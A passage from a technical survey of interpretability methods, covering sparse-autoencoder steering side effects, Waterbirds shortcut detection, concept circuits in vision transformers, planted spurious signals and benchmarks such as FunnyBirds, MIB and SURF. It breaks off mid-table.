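Most steering tests check only whether the intended concept changes, but in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) checked what else changes. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labelled for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could also make two concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together more often. They applied several kinds of sparse autoencoder to Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and compared the autoencoders with linear probes.

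Before steering, they measured how well the features matched the concepts. The mean correlation coefficient takes the feature most correlated with each concept and averages these correlations. Probes beat the autoencoders on this measure until the correlation between concepts in the training data reached about 0.9. Four further scores show where the features fall short:

- Disentanglement is 1 if each feature helps to predict only one concept, and 0 if it helps equally with all of them.
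- Completeness is 1 if a single feature holds everything useful for predicting a concept, and falls as the information spreads over more features.
- Informativeness measures how accurately a classifier can predict the concepts from all the features together.
- Explicitness is high if a simple classifier is enough.

The autoencoders scored high on everything except completeness. Most features responded to a single concept, but predicting one concept generally took about ten features. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected steering to be selective, and expected any failure to be too little effect on the intended concept rather than changes to others.

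They steered towards a concept by setting the feature most correlated with it to five times that feature's highest value in the training data. Probes at the model's final layer then measured the change in the log-odds of every concept. Selectivity is the change in the intended concept divided by the total change in the others. If steering towards "past tense" changes past tense by 3 and the other concepts by a total of 4, selectivity is 0.75. Independence is how much a concept changes when its own feature is steered, divided by how much it changes when the features for other concepts are steered. The table gives averages.

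| Autoencoder | Correlation in training data | Pythia: independence, selectivity | Gemma: independence, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32, 0.29 | 0.24, 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.23, 0.29 |
| Top-k | 0.1 | 0.60, 0.84 | 0.43, 0.45 |
| Top-k | 0.9 | 0.49, 0.53 | 0.76, 0.67 |
| Trained on differences between sentences | 0.1 | 0.42, 0.29 | 0.50, 0.37 |
| Trained on differences between sentences | 0.9 | 0.37, 0.50 | 0.72, 0.36 |

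Every average selectivity is below 1, so the unintended changes added up to more than the intended one. Each unintended change could still have been smaller than the intended one, because the total includes every value of the other three concepts, up to nine values in all. For example, nine changes of 0.4 add up to 3.6, more than an intended change of 3. Some individual features did much better than the averages, with a selectivity as high as 1.29.

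When the researchers steered two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of 0.98 or higher, so interactions between features don't explain the side effects. The effects add up this way even when each feature changes more than one concept. For example, if one feature changes tense by 3 and sentiment by 1, and another changes tense by −0.5 and sentiment by 2, steering both changes tense by 2.5 and sentiment by 3.

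Given these results, it is risky to assume that a feature that detects only one concept will also affect only that concept when steered. However, the test has limits. It uses probes to measure changes in what the final layer represents, so it doesn't directly show changes in the text the model writes. Steering at five times the maximum also pushes a feature far outside its normal range. Finally, choosing features by correlation may have picked the wrong ones to steer, since Mueller and colleagues cite earlier work in which the features that detect a concept hardly overlapped with those that control it.

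### Different examples give different concepts

A concept vector depends on the examples used to build it as well as on the network. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues explained one scene classifier with two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. For each of 32 concepts, they built one vector from each collection. The vectors detected their concepts well, with an average area under the ROC curve of 92.0% for ADE20k and 88.1% for Pascal, where guessing would give 50%. Yet the two vectors for the same concept were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.08.

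The brightness example suggests one way this can happen. The best probe for water is (1, −1) in a collection where brightness varies a lot, but (1, 0) works just as well in one where brightness barely varies. These two probes have a cosine similarity of 0.71, and with hundreds of dimensions, probes can differ in many more ways.

The explanations changed too. The classifier's "hockey arena" label depended on concepts such as "grandstand" and "ice rink" with ADE20k, but on "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. When the researchers labelled 123 neurons with each collection, 60 received very different labels. They suspect these differences arise from what the collections contain. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k ones. They recommend using examples that resemble the network's training data.

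Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that many concepts were harder to predict from a network's features than the classes they were supposed to explain. One explanation of "bathroom" used "toilet", "shower", "countertop", "bathtub" and "screen door", all of which were harder to predict than "bathroom". A network is unlikely to classify an image as a bathroom by using a bathtub concept that its features barely represent, so poor decodability can be evidence against use, even though good decodability doesn't establish use.

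### When detection is enough

Some kinds of monitoring don't require knowing whether the model uses the concept. A filter that flags photographs containing weapons is useful if it detects the weapons, whatever the network does with that information. It doesn't need the right location either, because a detector that takes the highest score in the image will still find the strongest evidence if it is stored in a patch of sky. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) describes failures of medical language models that a probe could detect but a fixed steering vector could not correct. The probe's warning could still be used to send the case to a doctor.

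This defence holds only if the examples used to fit the detector resemble the inputs it is later applied to. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a truth probe fitted in conversations with an ally failed completely at some layers when the model faced a rival. A probe fitted on a mixture of contexts could still recover the truth, so the information was present and the first probe had failed to generalise.

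Monitoring the model's behaviour is harder than monitoring its inputs. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, the features that changed the most answers barely changed the probe's output, so a change in the model could alter its behaviour without triggering an alarm. Whether the model uses the concept also matters if someone wants to remove the concept after detecting it, or wants a warning that the classifier is relying on the wrong evidence. For example, a water detector would respond to every image of a duck on a lake, even when the network recognised the duck by its bill.

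## What would each method reveal about the same faulty classifier?

The three families are easier to compare on a network whose fault researchers already know. Networks trained on the Waterbirds dataset tend to have such a fault. Its images combine birds from the CUB-200-2011 photo collection with land or water scenes from the Places collection. According to *Inference Dynamics* (2026), 95% of the waterbirds in the training images appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, while the test images mix birds and backgrounds more evenly. A network can therefore reach 95% accuracy on the training images by using only the background.

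### One fault, several correct answers

Suppose a network adds two scores, one for the bird and one for the background. A waterbird scores +1 and a landbird −1, while a water background scores +2 and a land background −2. Anything covered in grey scores 0. The network limits the total to the range from −1 to 1 and answers "waterbird" if the result is positive.

| Photograph | Total | Output | Label |
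|---|---|---|---|
| Duck on a lake | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 | Waterbird |
| Duck with the lake covered in grey | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 | Waterbird |
| Lake with the duck covered in grey | 0 + 2 = 2 | 1 | Waterbird |
| Duck on grass | 1 − 2 = −1 | −1 | Landbird (wrong) |
| Sparrow on a lake | −1 + 2 = 1 | 1 | Waterbird (wrong) |

The background decides the label whenever it is visible. Yet occlusion and the plain gradient give both the duck and the lake zero credit in the first photograph. They did the same in the earlier example, where either of two ducks was enough. With an all-grey baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the duck ⅓ and the lake ⅔, while SHAP gives them ½ each. Reading the network's weights gives 1 for the bird and 2 for the background.

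These numbers are all correct. Occlusion shows that the network can label this photograph without the lake, as long as nothing else replaces it. The weights show that the background influences the label more than the bird does when the two conflict. The blank occlusion map doesn't prove that the network ignores backgrounds, since replacing the lake with grass changes the label.

A concept map of "water" would correctly mark the lake, but it would look the same if a developer repaired the network by setting the final weight on the background to 0.

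Real heatmaps of one network differ in similar ways. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a classifier trained to associate a white square in the corner of an image with the label "automobile". On images with the square, the brightest point of the map falls inside it 96% of the time for a gradient map and 100% for Grad-CAM. On images without the square, the brightest point still falls in that corner 56% of the time for the gradient map and 92% for Grad-CAM. The textbook concludes that Grad-CAM is the more trustworthy detector. That is reasonable for someone checking the network for shortcuts, since a square in that corner would change the label. But a bright spot there is misleading as an explanation of why an image without the square got its label.

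### What each method measures

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, recommend stating the estimand of every method, meaning the quantity that would answer the question if someone could compute it exactly. They then place questions on the three rungs of a ladder devised by Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who works on causal inference. For the bird classifier, the rungs are:

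- Association: do water backgrounds go together with the label "waterbird"?
- Intervention: if someone changes the backgrounds, do the labels change on average?
- Counterfactual: would this particular duck have received a different label on grass?

Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher rung. The table applies this rule to the faulty classifier. Joshi and colleagues have no entry for reading weights, so the last row is derived from their definitions.

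| Method | Estimand | Rung | Likely report | What it misses | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | Sensitivity of the score at one photograph, or a region's contribution relative to a baseline | Association | The lake matters here | What another background would do, and whether other photographs behave alike | Swap backgrounds in many photographs |
| Concept location with a probe | Whether a linear boundary separates activations with and without water | Association | These patches contain water | Whether the label depends on water | Remove or swap the water direction |
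| Circuit search | Effect on the output of replacing internal activations | Intervention | Changing these parts changes the label | Whether other parts can do the same job | Ablate the alternatives, on new images too |
| Weight analysis (derived) | Strength of the direct connection between two parts | Intervention, for that connection only | "Water" feeds into "waterbird" | Whether real photographs use the connection, and its effect on the label | Delete the connection and measure accuracy |

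The last row reflects the difference between a weight's effect on a unit's input and its effect on the label. If the weight from "water" to a later unit is 2, raising "water" by 1 raises that unit's input by 2 along the direct path. The analyst knows this without running the intervention. The effect on the label also depends on the other paths, on thresholds and on the photograph, so the analyst can only predict it from the weight. Deleting the connection and running the network would test that prediction, and Joshi and colleagues list editing a model's weights as an intervention.

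Their placement of attribution is open to question. They call its evidence associational even when the method removes part of an input, but elsewhere they count changing a prompt as an intervention. By that standard, occlusion is also an intervention, though it covers part of a single image with an unnatural grey patch. It can't support a general claim about lakes, which would require averaging the effect over many photographs.

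Counterfactual claims may be easier to establish here than in the language models that Joshi and colleagues discuss. They point out that a counterfactual requires knowing what stays fixed. If an image classifier has no randomness, the photograph and the weights fully determine its output, so running it on the same duck with a grass background seems to show what it would have output with that patch of grass. Another patch could give a different result.

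Joshi and colleagues also checked 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half used wording that could suggest a higher rung than the method supported. The figure is rough, because language models classified the claims and people checked only some of the results. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) uses strong wording about Waterbirds. It tracked a measure of the bird's influence relative to the background's, which fell from 1.154 to 0.356 during training, and called its analysis the "definitive conclusion" that the network learned the shortcut. The drop gives good reason to suspect a shortcut, but showing that the background drives the labels requires a test that changes the background.

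### Changing the background

*Inference Dynamics* uses such a test, replacing a photograph's land background with water, or the reverse, while leaving the bird's pixels unchanged. The new background comes from another image in the same part of the dataset, so the network never has to process the kind of grey or blurred area that was absent from its training images.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) adds the opposite edit, which pastes a bird of the other class onto the same background. For the toy network, replacing the duck on the lake with a sparrow leaves the output at 1, which shows that the bird's identity has no effect there. For comparison, the paper also includes edits that should not matter, such as flipping the image or slightly changing its colours. If a flip changes the score as much as a background swap does, the swap is weak evidence that the classifier relies on the background.

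The same paper added a second shortcut, a faint watermark, to its version of Waterbirds. The watermark had only a weak effect on its own, but it lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points on top of the background's effect. An analyst who looked no further than the background shortcut would have missed it. The paper also estimated that the network relied on the bird more than on either shortcut, so training on Waterbirds doesn't always produce a classifier as extreme as the toy one.

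A simpler test keeps only the bird or only the background. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) did this for 1,000 test images and filled the removed part with the image's average colour. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| What the classifier received | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the image regions it normally uses | 97.6 | 70.5 | 77.0 | 98.2 |
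| Bird regions only | 88.7 | 78.1 | 84.1 | 89.3 |
| Background only | 90.6 | 30.3 | 34.5 | 97.3 |

Removing the background helped the classifier when the background conflicted with the bird and hurt it when the two agreed. The classifier called about 70% of the landbirds on water "waterbird" when it was given only the background. It evidently used both the bird and the background, and a single heatmap could not have shown that the background helps in some photographs and harms in others. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the classifier's own masks determined what counted as the bird, and the filled area may still have revealed the bird's outline.

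### Concept circuits in vision transformers

Weight analysis could in principle reveal the shortcut as a connection between "water" and "waterbird". In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) looked for such connections in three vision transformers: CLIP, DINO and a ViT trained on ImageNet labels. For each model, they first trained a cross-layer transcoder, with a dictionary of 6,144 features, as a substitute for the MLP layers. They then read the transcoder's weights rather than the vision transformer's own.

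The weight from concept s to a later concept t is

w(s→t) = ⟨Σₗ dₛ,ₗ , eₜ⟩

where dₛ,ₗ is the decoder vector that s writes to layer l, eₜ is the encoder vector of t, and the sum covers the layers between them. A large weight may be interference between concepts that hardly ever occur together, so Chen and colleagues multiply it by the frequency with which both are active:

ŵ(s→t) = P(aₛ > 0 and aₜ > 0) × w(s→t)

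where a is a concept's activation. Suppose "keyboard" has a weight of 5 to "duck" but the two are active together in 1% of cases, while "bill" has a weight of 2 and is active with "duck" in 30%. The corrected weights are 0.05 and 0.6, so "bill" moves ahead of "keyboard".

The researchers tested the correction on 50 random ImageNet classes. For each class, they set the ten highest-weighted concepts to their average activations. The table shows the accuracy afterward.

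| Model | Nothing removed | Ten random concepts | Top ten by raw weight | Top ten by joint activity alone | Top ten by corrected weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| ViT | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The corrected weights picked out the most important concepts in all three models. The comparison with joint activity matters most because it shows that the weights add information missing from the activation statistics. The random concepts are a weaker comparison because many may rarely be active, and removing them raised CLIP's accuracy by 6 points.

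Chen and colleagues describe the result as independent of the input, which is true of w but not entirely of ŵ, because the frequencies come from a dataset. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, the correction multiplies a property of the substitute's weights by an association in the data. A different collection of photographs could therefore change the ranking.

### Finding a shortcut and removing one

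To find shortcuts, Chen and colleagues take the concept that most influences a class and look for earlier concepts that have a large weight to it but are rarely active with it in images of the class. In the ViT trained on ImageNet, this procedure linked "graffiti" to "freight car" and "bird feeder" to "hummingbird". Earlier work had found the same two shortcuts by other means, which supports the result, but two examples are too few to estimate how often the procedure raises false alarms.

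Chen and colleagues did not try this procedure on Waterbirds, where it would probably fail. Water appears behind 95% of the waterbirds in the training images, so it would have both a large weight and frequent joint activity, a combination they classify as causal. They use three photo collections to avoid the bias of any single one, but ducks usually sit on water in ordinary photographs too. The procedure is better suited to shortcuts that are rare within a class, such as graffiti on freight cars.

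They used Waterbirds to test removal instead. The classifier was a linear probe on the final activations of CLIP. For this they needed circuits for particular images, which measure the effect of one concept on another as

A(s→t) = aₛ × ∂aₜ/∂aₛ

and add up the effects over all patches. They found one circuit for training images with water backgrounds and another for those with land backgrounds. Concepts in both circuits should describe birds, and concepts in only one should describe backgrounds. They then replaced the second kind with their average activations.

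| Method | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Random active concepts removed | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Sparse autoencoder (BatchTopK version) | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| SpLiCE, with background concepts chosen by hand | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Concept circuits | 0.95 | 0.71 |

Accuracy rose by 23 points for waterbirds on land and fell by 3 points for landbirds on land. This is interventional evidence that the removed concepts affected the classifier's labels. However, both groups in the table have land backgrounds, and an edit that made the classifier predict "waterbird" more often would also produce both changes. Results for landbirds on water would distinguish the two explanations, because such an edit would lower accuracy for that group, while removing the shortcut should raise it.

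The selection step could also remove concepts that describe the bird, because most training images with water also contain waterbirds. If the water circuit includes a concept such as "webbed feet" that the land circuit lacks, the method would remove it along with the background. The procedure also requires knowing which images contain water, so it can repair a suspected shortcut but not discover an unknown one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that transcoders capture attention only indirectly, which is a serious limitation for a background shortcut because attention carries information from the lake's patches to the class token.

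### Shortcuts that researchers planted

On Waterbirds, everyone already knows which spurious signal to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when the user doesn't know. Julius Adebayo, who also led the weight randomisation tests, and his colleagues trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added one of three signals to the training images of a single class: a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

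They verified each fault before testing any explanation. A network counted as faulty if adding the signal moved more than 85% of images into the chosen class, counting only images that had lacked the signal and that the network had assigned to other classes. It counted as normal if none of the signals did this more than 10% of the time. This check is itself an intervention, and it provides independent evidence of what the network uses, which most tests of heatmaps lack.

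For attribution, the researchers used SSIM to compare each heatmap with an ideal map that marks only the planted signal. An SSIM of 1 means the two maps are identical. A useful method should produce a high value for the faulty network and a low one for the normal network, which ignores the signal. The table shows the results for the tag.

| Method | Hand X-rays: faulty network | Hand X-rays: normal network | Dogs: faulty network | Dogs: normal network |
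|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps marked the tag almost as strongly when it didn't affect the classification as when it did. For dogs, the gradient maps of the normal network were even closer to the ideal map than those of the faulty one. A person who saw a bright tag could not have told which network was faulty. The blur was hard to detect with any of the four methods.

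The concept method was TCAV, which tests how strongly a class score responds to movement along a concept vector. When the researchers tested for the tag, the stripes and the blur, it detected the first two but not the blur. It also raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, the results for faulty and normal networks did not differ significantly. On a bird classifier, an analyst who tested "beak", "wing" and "webbed feet" but not "water" could miss the shortcut in the same way.

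A third approach, influence functions, ranks training images by their effect on a prediction. When a faulty network classified an image with the planted signal, more of the top-ranked training images also contained the signal. This method again depends on choosing the right image to examine. The study did not include weight analysis.

In the final experiment, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

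| Explanation shown | Normal network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had a warning and saw TCAV results rejected the faulty network. The study's title is slightly stronger than these ratings justify. Without a warning, people did not detect the fault, but SmoothGrad and TCAV still raised some doubt about the faulty network. They lowered its median rating from 4 to 3 and left the normal network's at 4.

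### Would looking at the test images be enough?

A sceptic can object that heatmaps add little, because the analyst already has the test images and could simply check which ones the classifier gets wrong. Chen and colleagues' classifier was right for 98% of landbirds on land but only 48% of waterbirds on land, and that gap reveals the fault without a heatmap.

The objection is convincing for Waterbirds because its test set contains many birds on the wrong background. If the test images had the same proportions as the training images, only about 50 in 1,000 would show a bird on the wrong background, and the toy network would score 95%. If all the birds matched their backgrounds, the network would make no mistakes, but an Integrated Gradients map would still give two thirds of the credit to the lake. The best reply is that attribution can draw attention to a cue that the available images never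 separate from the right answer. The analyst can then create the missing images by swapping backgrounds.

There is some evidence that people benefit in this way. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes an early study of LIME with a classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the snow behind the wolves. Participants judged the classifier after seeing ten of its predictions, and trusted it less after seeing explanations of the same predictions. The explanations probably helped, since participants had already seen the images, but a second look may have helped too, and the bias was easy to spot. A review, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), also reports benefits for detecting bias, but no convincing evidence that heatmaps help people with simple image classification.

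*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) found that people who saw uninformative maps alongside a classifier's predictions were worse at predicting its answers than people who saw the predictions alone. So the reply to the sceptic works only if the map is faithful and the person recognises what it shows, and Adebayo and colleagues' participants mostly did not recognise it without a warning.

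The maps may contain more information than people can see in them. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, trained a second network to tell faulty classifiers from normal ones by their Integrated Gradients maps. On images of simple 3D shapes, this network was right at least 98% of the time. It succeeded even on images without the planted signal, where people could see nothing obvious in the maps. But it had learned from the maps of 70 classifiers with one known shortcut and 70 without it, which someone auditing a single bird classifier would not have.

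## How can explanations of different kinds be scored on one scale?

A heatmap gives a number for each region, a concept method gives directions and scores, and a weight analysis gives connections between parts of a network. A researcher has to convert these into the same unit before scoring them together. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library that offers both attribution and concept methods for language models. The library evaluates attributions by insertion and deletion, and concepts by seven other metrics, such as how well they reconstruct the activations. A user can rank methods within each kind, but the library has no score for comparing the two kinds.

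Researchers have tried four shared units: parts of an object, components inside a network, the errors of a substitute predictor, and human performance.

### Parts of an object

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduces 50,500 computer-generated images of 50 imaginary bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The researchers can render the same scene without the beak instead of covering the beak with a grey square. They also trained the networks on birds with missing parts, so an image of a beakless bird resembles their training images. If the remaining parts fit several species, the training labels count all of them as correct.

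To compare explanations of different types, the benchmark converts each one into an importance value for each part. For a heatmap, this is the sum of the values inside the part. Suppose the sums are 50 for the beak, 30 for the wings, 12 for the tail, 6 for the feet and 2 for the eyes. The benchmark also lists as important every part whose share of the total exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 20%, the list contains the beak and the wings. For each method, Hesse and colleagues choose the threshold that best balances listing too few parts against listing too many.

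Three scores, each between 0 and 1, then compare these values with the network's behaviour.

The completeness score uses the list of parts. If the list is right, a bird with only the listed parts should keep its label, and a bird without them should get a different one. The list should also include a set of parts sufficient to identify the species. A map that highlighted everything would pass these tests, so half of the score depends on leaving out parts and background objects whose removal lowers the class score by less than 5%.

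To score correctness, the researchers remove one part at a time and compute the rank correlation ρ between the drops in the class score and the importance values. Suppose that removing the wings causes the largest drop and removing the beak the second largest, but the importance values swap these two and rank the other three parts correctly. Then ρ is 0.9. The score is (1 + ρ)/2, which is 0.95 here. A method whose importance values are uncorrelated with the drops gets 0.5, not 0.

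Contrastivity tests whether the explanation changes with the label. Suppose a bird shares its beak and feet with species A, and its wings and tail with species B. An explanation of the score for A should give the beak and feet more weight than an explanation of the score for B does, and the wings and tail less. Random maps would pass about half of these comparisons. A method that produces the same map for every label, such as attention rollout, passes none.

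Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of method and network. They ran six general methods, including Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, RISE and LIME, on three networks each. The other six combinations were two methods for transformers and four networks designed to be explainable. BagNet, which classifies small patches almost independently and adds up the results, had the highest average of the three scores. Chefer and colleagues' relevance method for transformers came second, and Integrated Gradients did best among the general methods. Every method was weak on correctness. Most could find the important parts but not rank them correctly.

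The scores depended on the network as well as the explanation method. The general methods scored higher on VGG16, an older convolutional network, than on ResNet-50, and the ranking of some methods changed between networks. BagNet's lead may also be due to the network, because the correctness score removes parts one at a time, which suits a network that processes regions separately. A high score can therefore mean that the network is easy to explain, so only comparisons on the same network isolate the effect of the explanation method.

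One of the 24, ProtoPNet, explains a label by matching patches of the image to patches from its training data, called prototypes, instead of producing a heatmap. It scored poorly on correctness and contrastivity, and a closer look at 1,000 of its patches suggests why. Only 510 showed a bird part that also appeared in the matching prototype, and about a quarter showed no bird part. This problem exists however the explanation is converted into part importances. More generally, though, Hesse and colleagues warn that there may be no single correct way to do that conversion, and that comparisons between types of explanation are not entirely fair.

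The same difficulty affects Elisha and colleagues' recent use of the benchmark to test ConEx, their method for combining concepts with heatmaps, on ResNet-50. The last column of the table converts correctness back into a rank correlation, assuming they used the original formula.

| Method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Rank correlation behind correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
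| Grad-CAM | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Score-CAM | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Iterated Attributions | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| ConEx | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.28 |

ConEx beat all four, but it had an advantage because the researchers gave it the benchmark's five bird parts as its concepts. The heatmap methods had no information about what the test would measure. The comparison also left out Integrated Gradients, the best general method in the original study, because the researchers chose competitors by their insertion and deletion scores. Even ConEx had a rank correlation of only 0.28, so its ranking of the parts by importance was only weakly related to the effects of removing them.

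FunnyBirds scores only explanations that can be expressed as the importance of a part in one image, so it can't score a statement such as "this head writes a shore direction."

### Components inside a language model

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), uses the model's own components as the unit. It has two tracks, one for methods that find the circuit responsible for a task and one for methods that find where the model computes a particular concept. It covers four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B, and tasks such as two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions, and completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

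In the circuit track, a method scores the connections between attention heads and MLP layers. The benchmark keeps the highest-scoring connections and replaces the signal in the rest with what it would be for a counterfactual prompt, for example one with the names changed. Let m be the model's preference for the correct answer over the counterfactual one. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

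where N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. If the preference is 6 for the full model, −2 with everything replaced and 4 for the circuit, f is 6/8 = 0.75.

Some methods select whole heads or single dimensions instead of connections, so circuits need a common measure of size. A head counts as all of its outgoing connections, and one dimension out of 768 counts as 1/768 of each of those connections. The benchmark measures f at sizes from 0.1% of the connections upwards and summarises the curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. A circuit with f = 1.5 gives a stronger preference for the right answer than the full model does. This raises the CPR, but it also raises the CMD because the circuit's behaviour differs from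 the model's.

The table gives the CMD of the main methods in four of the eleven combinations of task and language model.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Multiple choice, Gemma | Easy science questions, Llama | Hard science questions, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Similarity between what one part writes and another reads (information flow routes) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
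| Attribution to whole components, with integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Attribution to connections, with plain gradients | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Attribution to connections, with integrated gradients from the input | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The last method did best on average over both metrics. It estimates the effect of replacing each connection by averaging gradients over five steps, much as Integrated Gradients does for pixels. Methods that choose whole components did worse, probably because choosing a component means including all of its connections.

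Calculating the exact effect of every connection did not reliably beat the estimates. It gave the best CMD on GPT-2, 0.02, but 0.49 on the same task in Qwen-2.5, where the gradient methods reached 0.15 or lower. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it because it is slow. They also point out that it replaces one connection at a time, so its results may not predict the effect of changing many together. Occlusion failed on the two ducks for the same reason.

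The top-scoring methods had another advantage, because they estimated effects with the same counterfactual prompts that the benchmark uses for scoring. Mueller and colleagues expected this to help, and methods that instead used average activations did worse.

In the concept track, researchers first write down a simple algorithm that the model might follow, such as carrying the one in addition. A method has to find the features of an activation that hold the carried digit. For example, the carry is 1 in 17 + 25 and 0 in 30 + 47. If the features are right, copying them from the second prompt into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that give the expected answer. This tests whether the model uses the concept, which high scores on a concept map can't show.

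The next table gives the average over layers for Llama. It includes two entries from late 2025, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*.

| Features | Continent of a city | Position of the right answer | Carried digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 53 | 46 | 35 |
| Principal components | 62 | 53 | 37 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 64 | 58 | 38 |
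| Single dimensions of the activation | 68 | 66 | 47 |
| Directions trained on the swaps (distributed alignment search) | 75 | 77 | 54 |
| New: trained directions plus a fixed nonlinear function | 84 | not submitted | 53 |
| New: trained directions plus a small neural network | 83 | 81 | not submitted |

Sparse autoencoder features, which are meant to correspond to concepts, did worse than the raw dimensions of the activation, even though the same procedure selected the useful features in both cases. Distributed alignment search did best of the original methods, but it is the only one that learns its directions from the swaps themselves, so Mueller and colleagues treat it as a target for methods that don't. All the methods did badly on the carried digit, but the benchmark can't distinguish a failure of the method from the possibility that the models don't carry the one at all, in which case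 a low score would be correct.

The new entries have the opposite problem. Arad and colleagues cite work showing that nonlinear features can fit almost any variable, including ones the model does not contain. A small network trained on the swaps might itself compute the answer's position. The new entries' higher scores therefore need a check that the model contained the variable to begin with.

Three teams submitted eight new circuit methods to the same shared task. One entry averaged the scores of four existing methods and raised the best CPR on the names task from 2.30 to 2.43 for GPT-2 and from 1.63 to 1.88 for Qwen. Another discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the training data. It matched or came close to the best CMD in most combinations of task and model, but on multiple choice in Llama it got 0.45, worse than the 0.09 that plain gradients got. Arad and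 colleagues conclude that no method is a clear winner, and they did not compare running times.

A CPR of 2.43 means that the circuits favored the right answer far more strongly than the whole model did. The same entry had a CMD of 0.03 on GPT-2. One series of circuits can't have produced both numbers, because a series with an average f of 2.43 would have a CMD of at least 1.43. The entry must have used one series to boost the right answer and another to match the model's behavior, and only the second explains what the model does.

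MIB leaves out image models. Its concept track also drops every example that the model got wrong, so it can't assess explanations of mistakes. The two tracks use different metrics, so a CMD of 0.06 on one can't be compared with a swap accuracy of 77% on the other.

### The errors of a substitute predictor

We should be able to calculate a network's output from a faithful explanation. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) bases a measure called Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF) on this idea and applies it to concept methods that find their concepts without labels. For each class, these methods give a set of concept vectors and the importance of each one. SURF predicts the class score by multiplying each concept's strength in the image by its importance and adding up the results. If "bill" has a strength of 3 and an importance of 2, and "water" has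 a strength of 2 and an importance of 1, the predicted "waterbird" score is 6 + 2 = 8. If the network's real score is 9, the error is 1.

SURF measures this error over all classes, not just the highest-scoring one. It converts the network's and the substitute's scores into probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences. If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the substitute gives them 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the distance is 0.1. The distance ranges from 0, for identical predictions, to 1.

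Two earlier concept methods, ICE and ConceptSHAP, had their own tests of this kind. Kumar and Ahuja checked all three tests on explanations whose quality they already knew. The best possible explanation of a network's final layer is the layer itself, so they used its weights as the concept vectors and importances. They then made the explanation worse by randomising the importances, then the vectors too. Each cell shows how often the substitute chose the same label as the network, followed by the probability distance.

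| Explanation | ICE's test | ConceptSHAP's test | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
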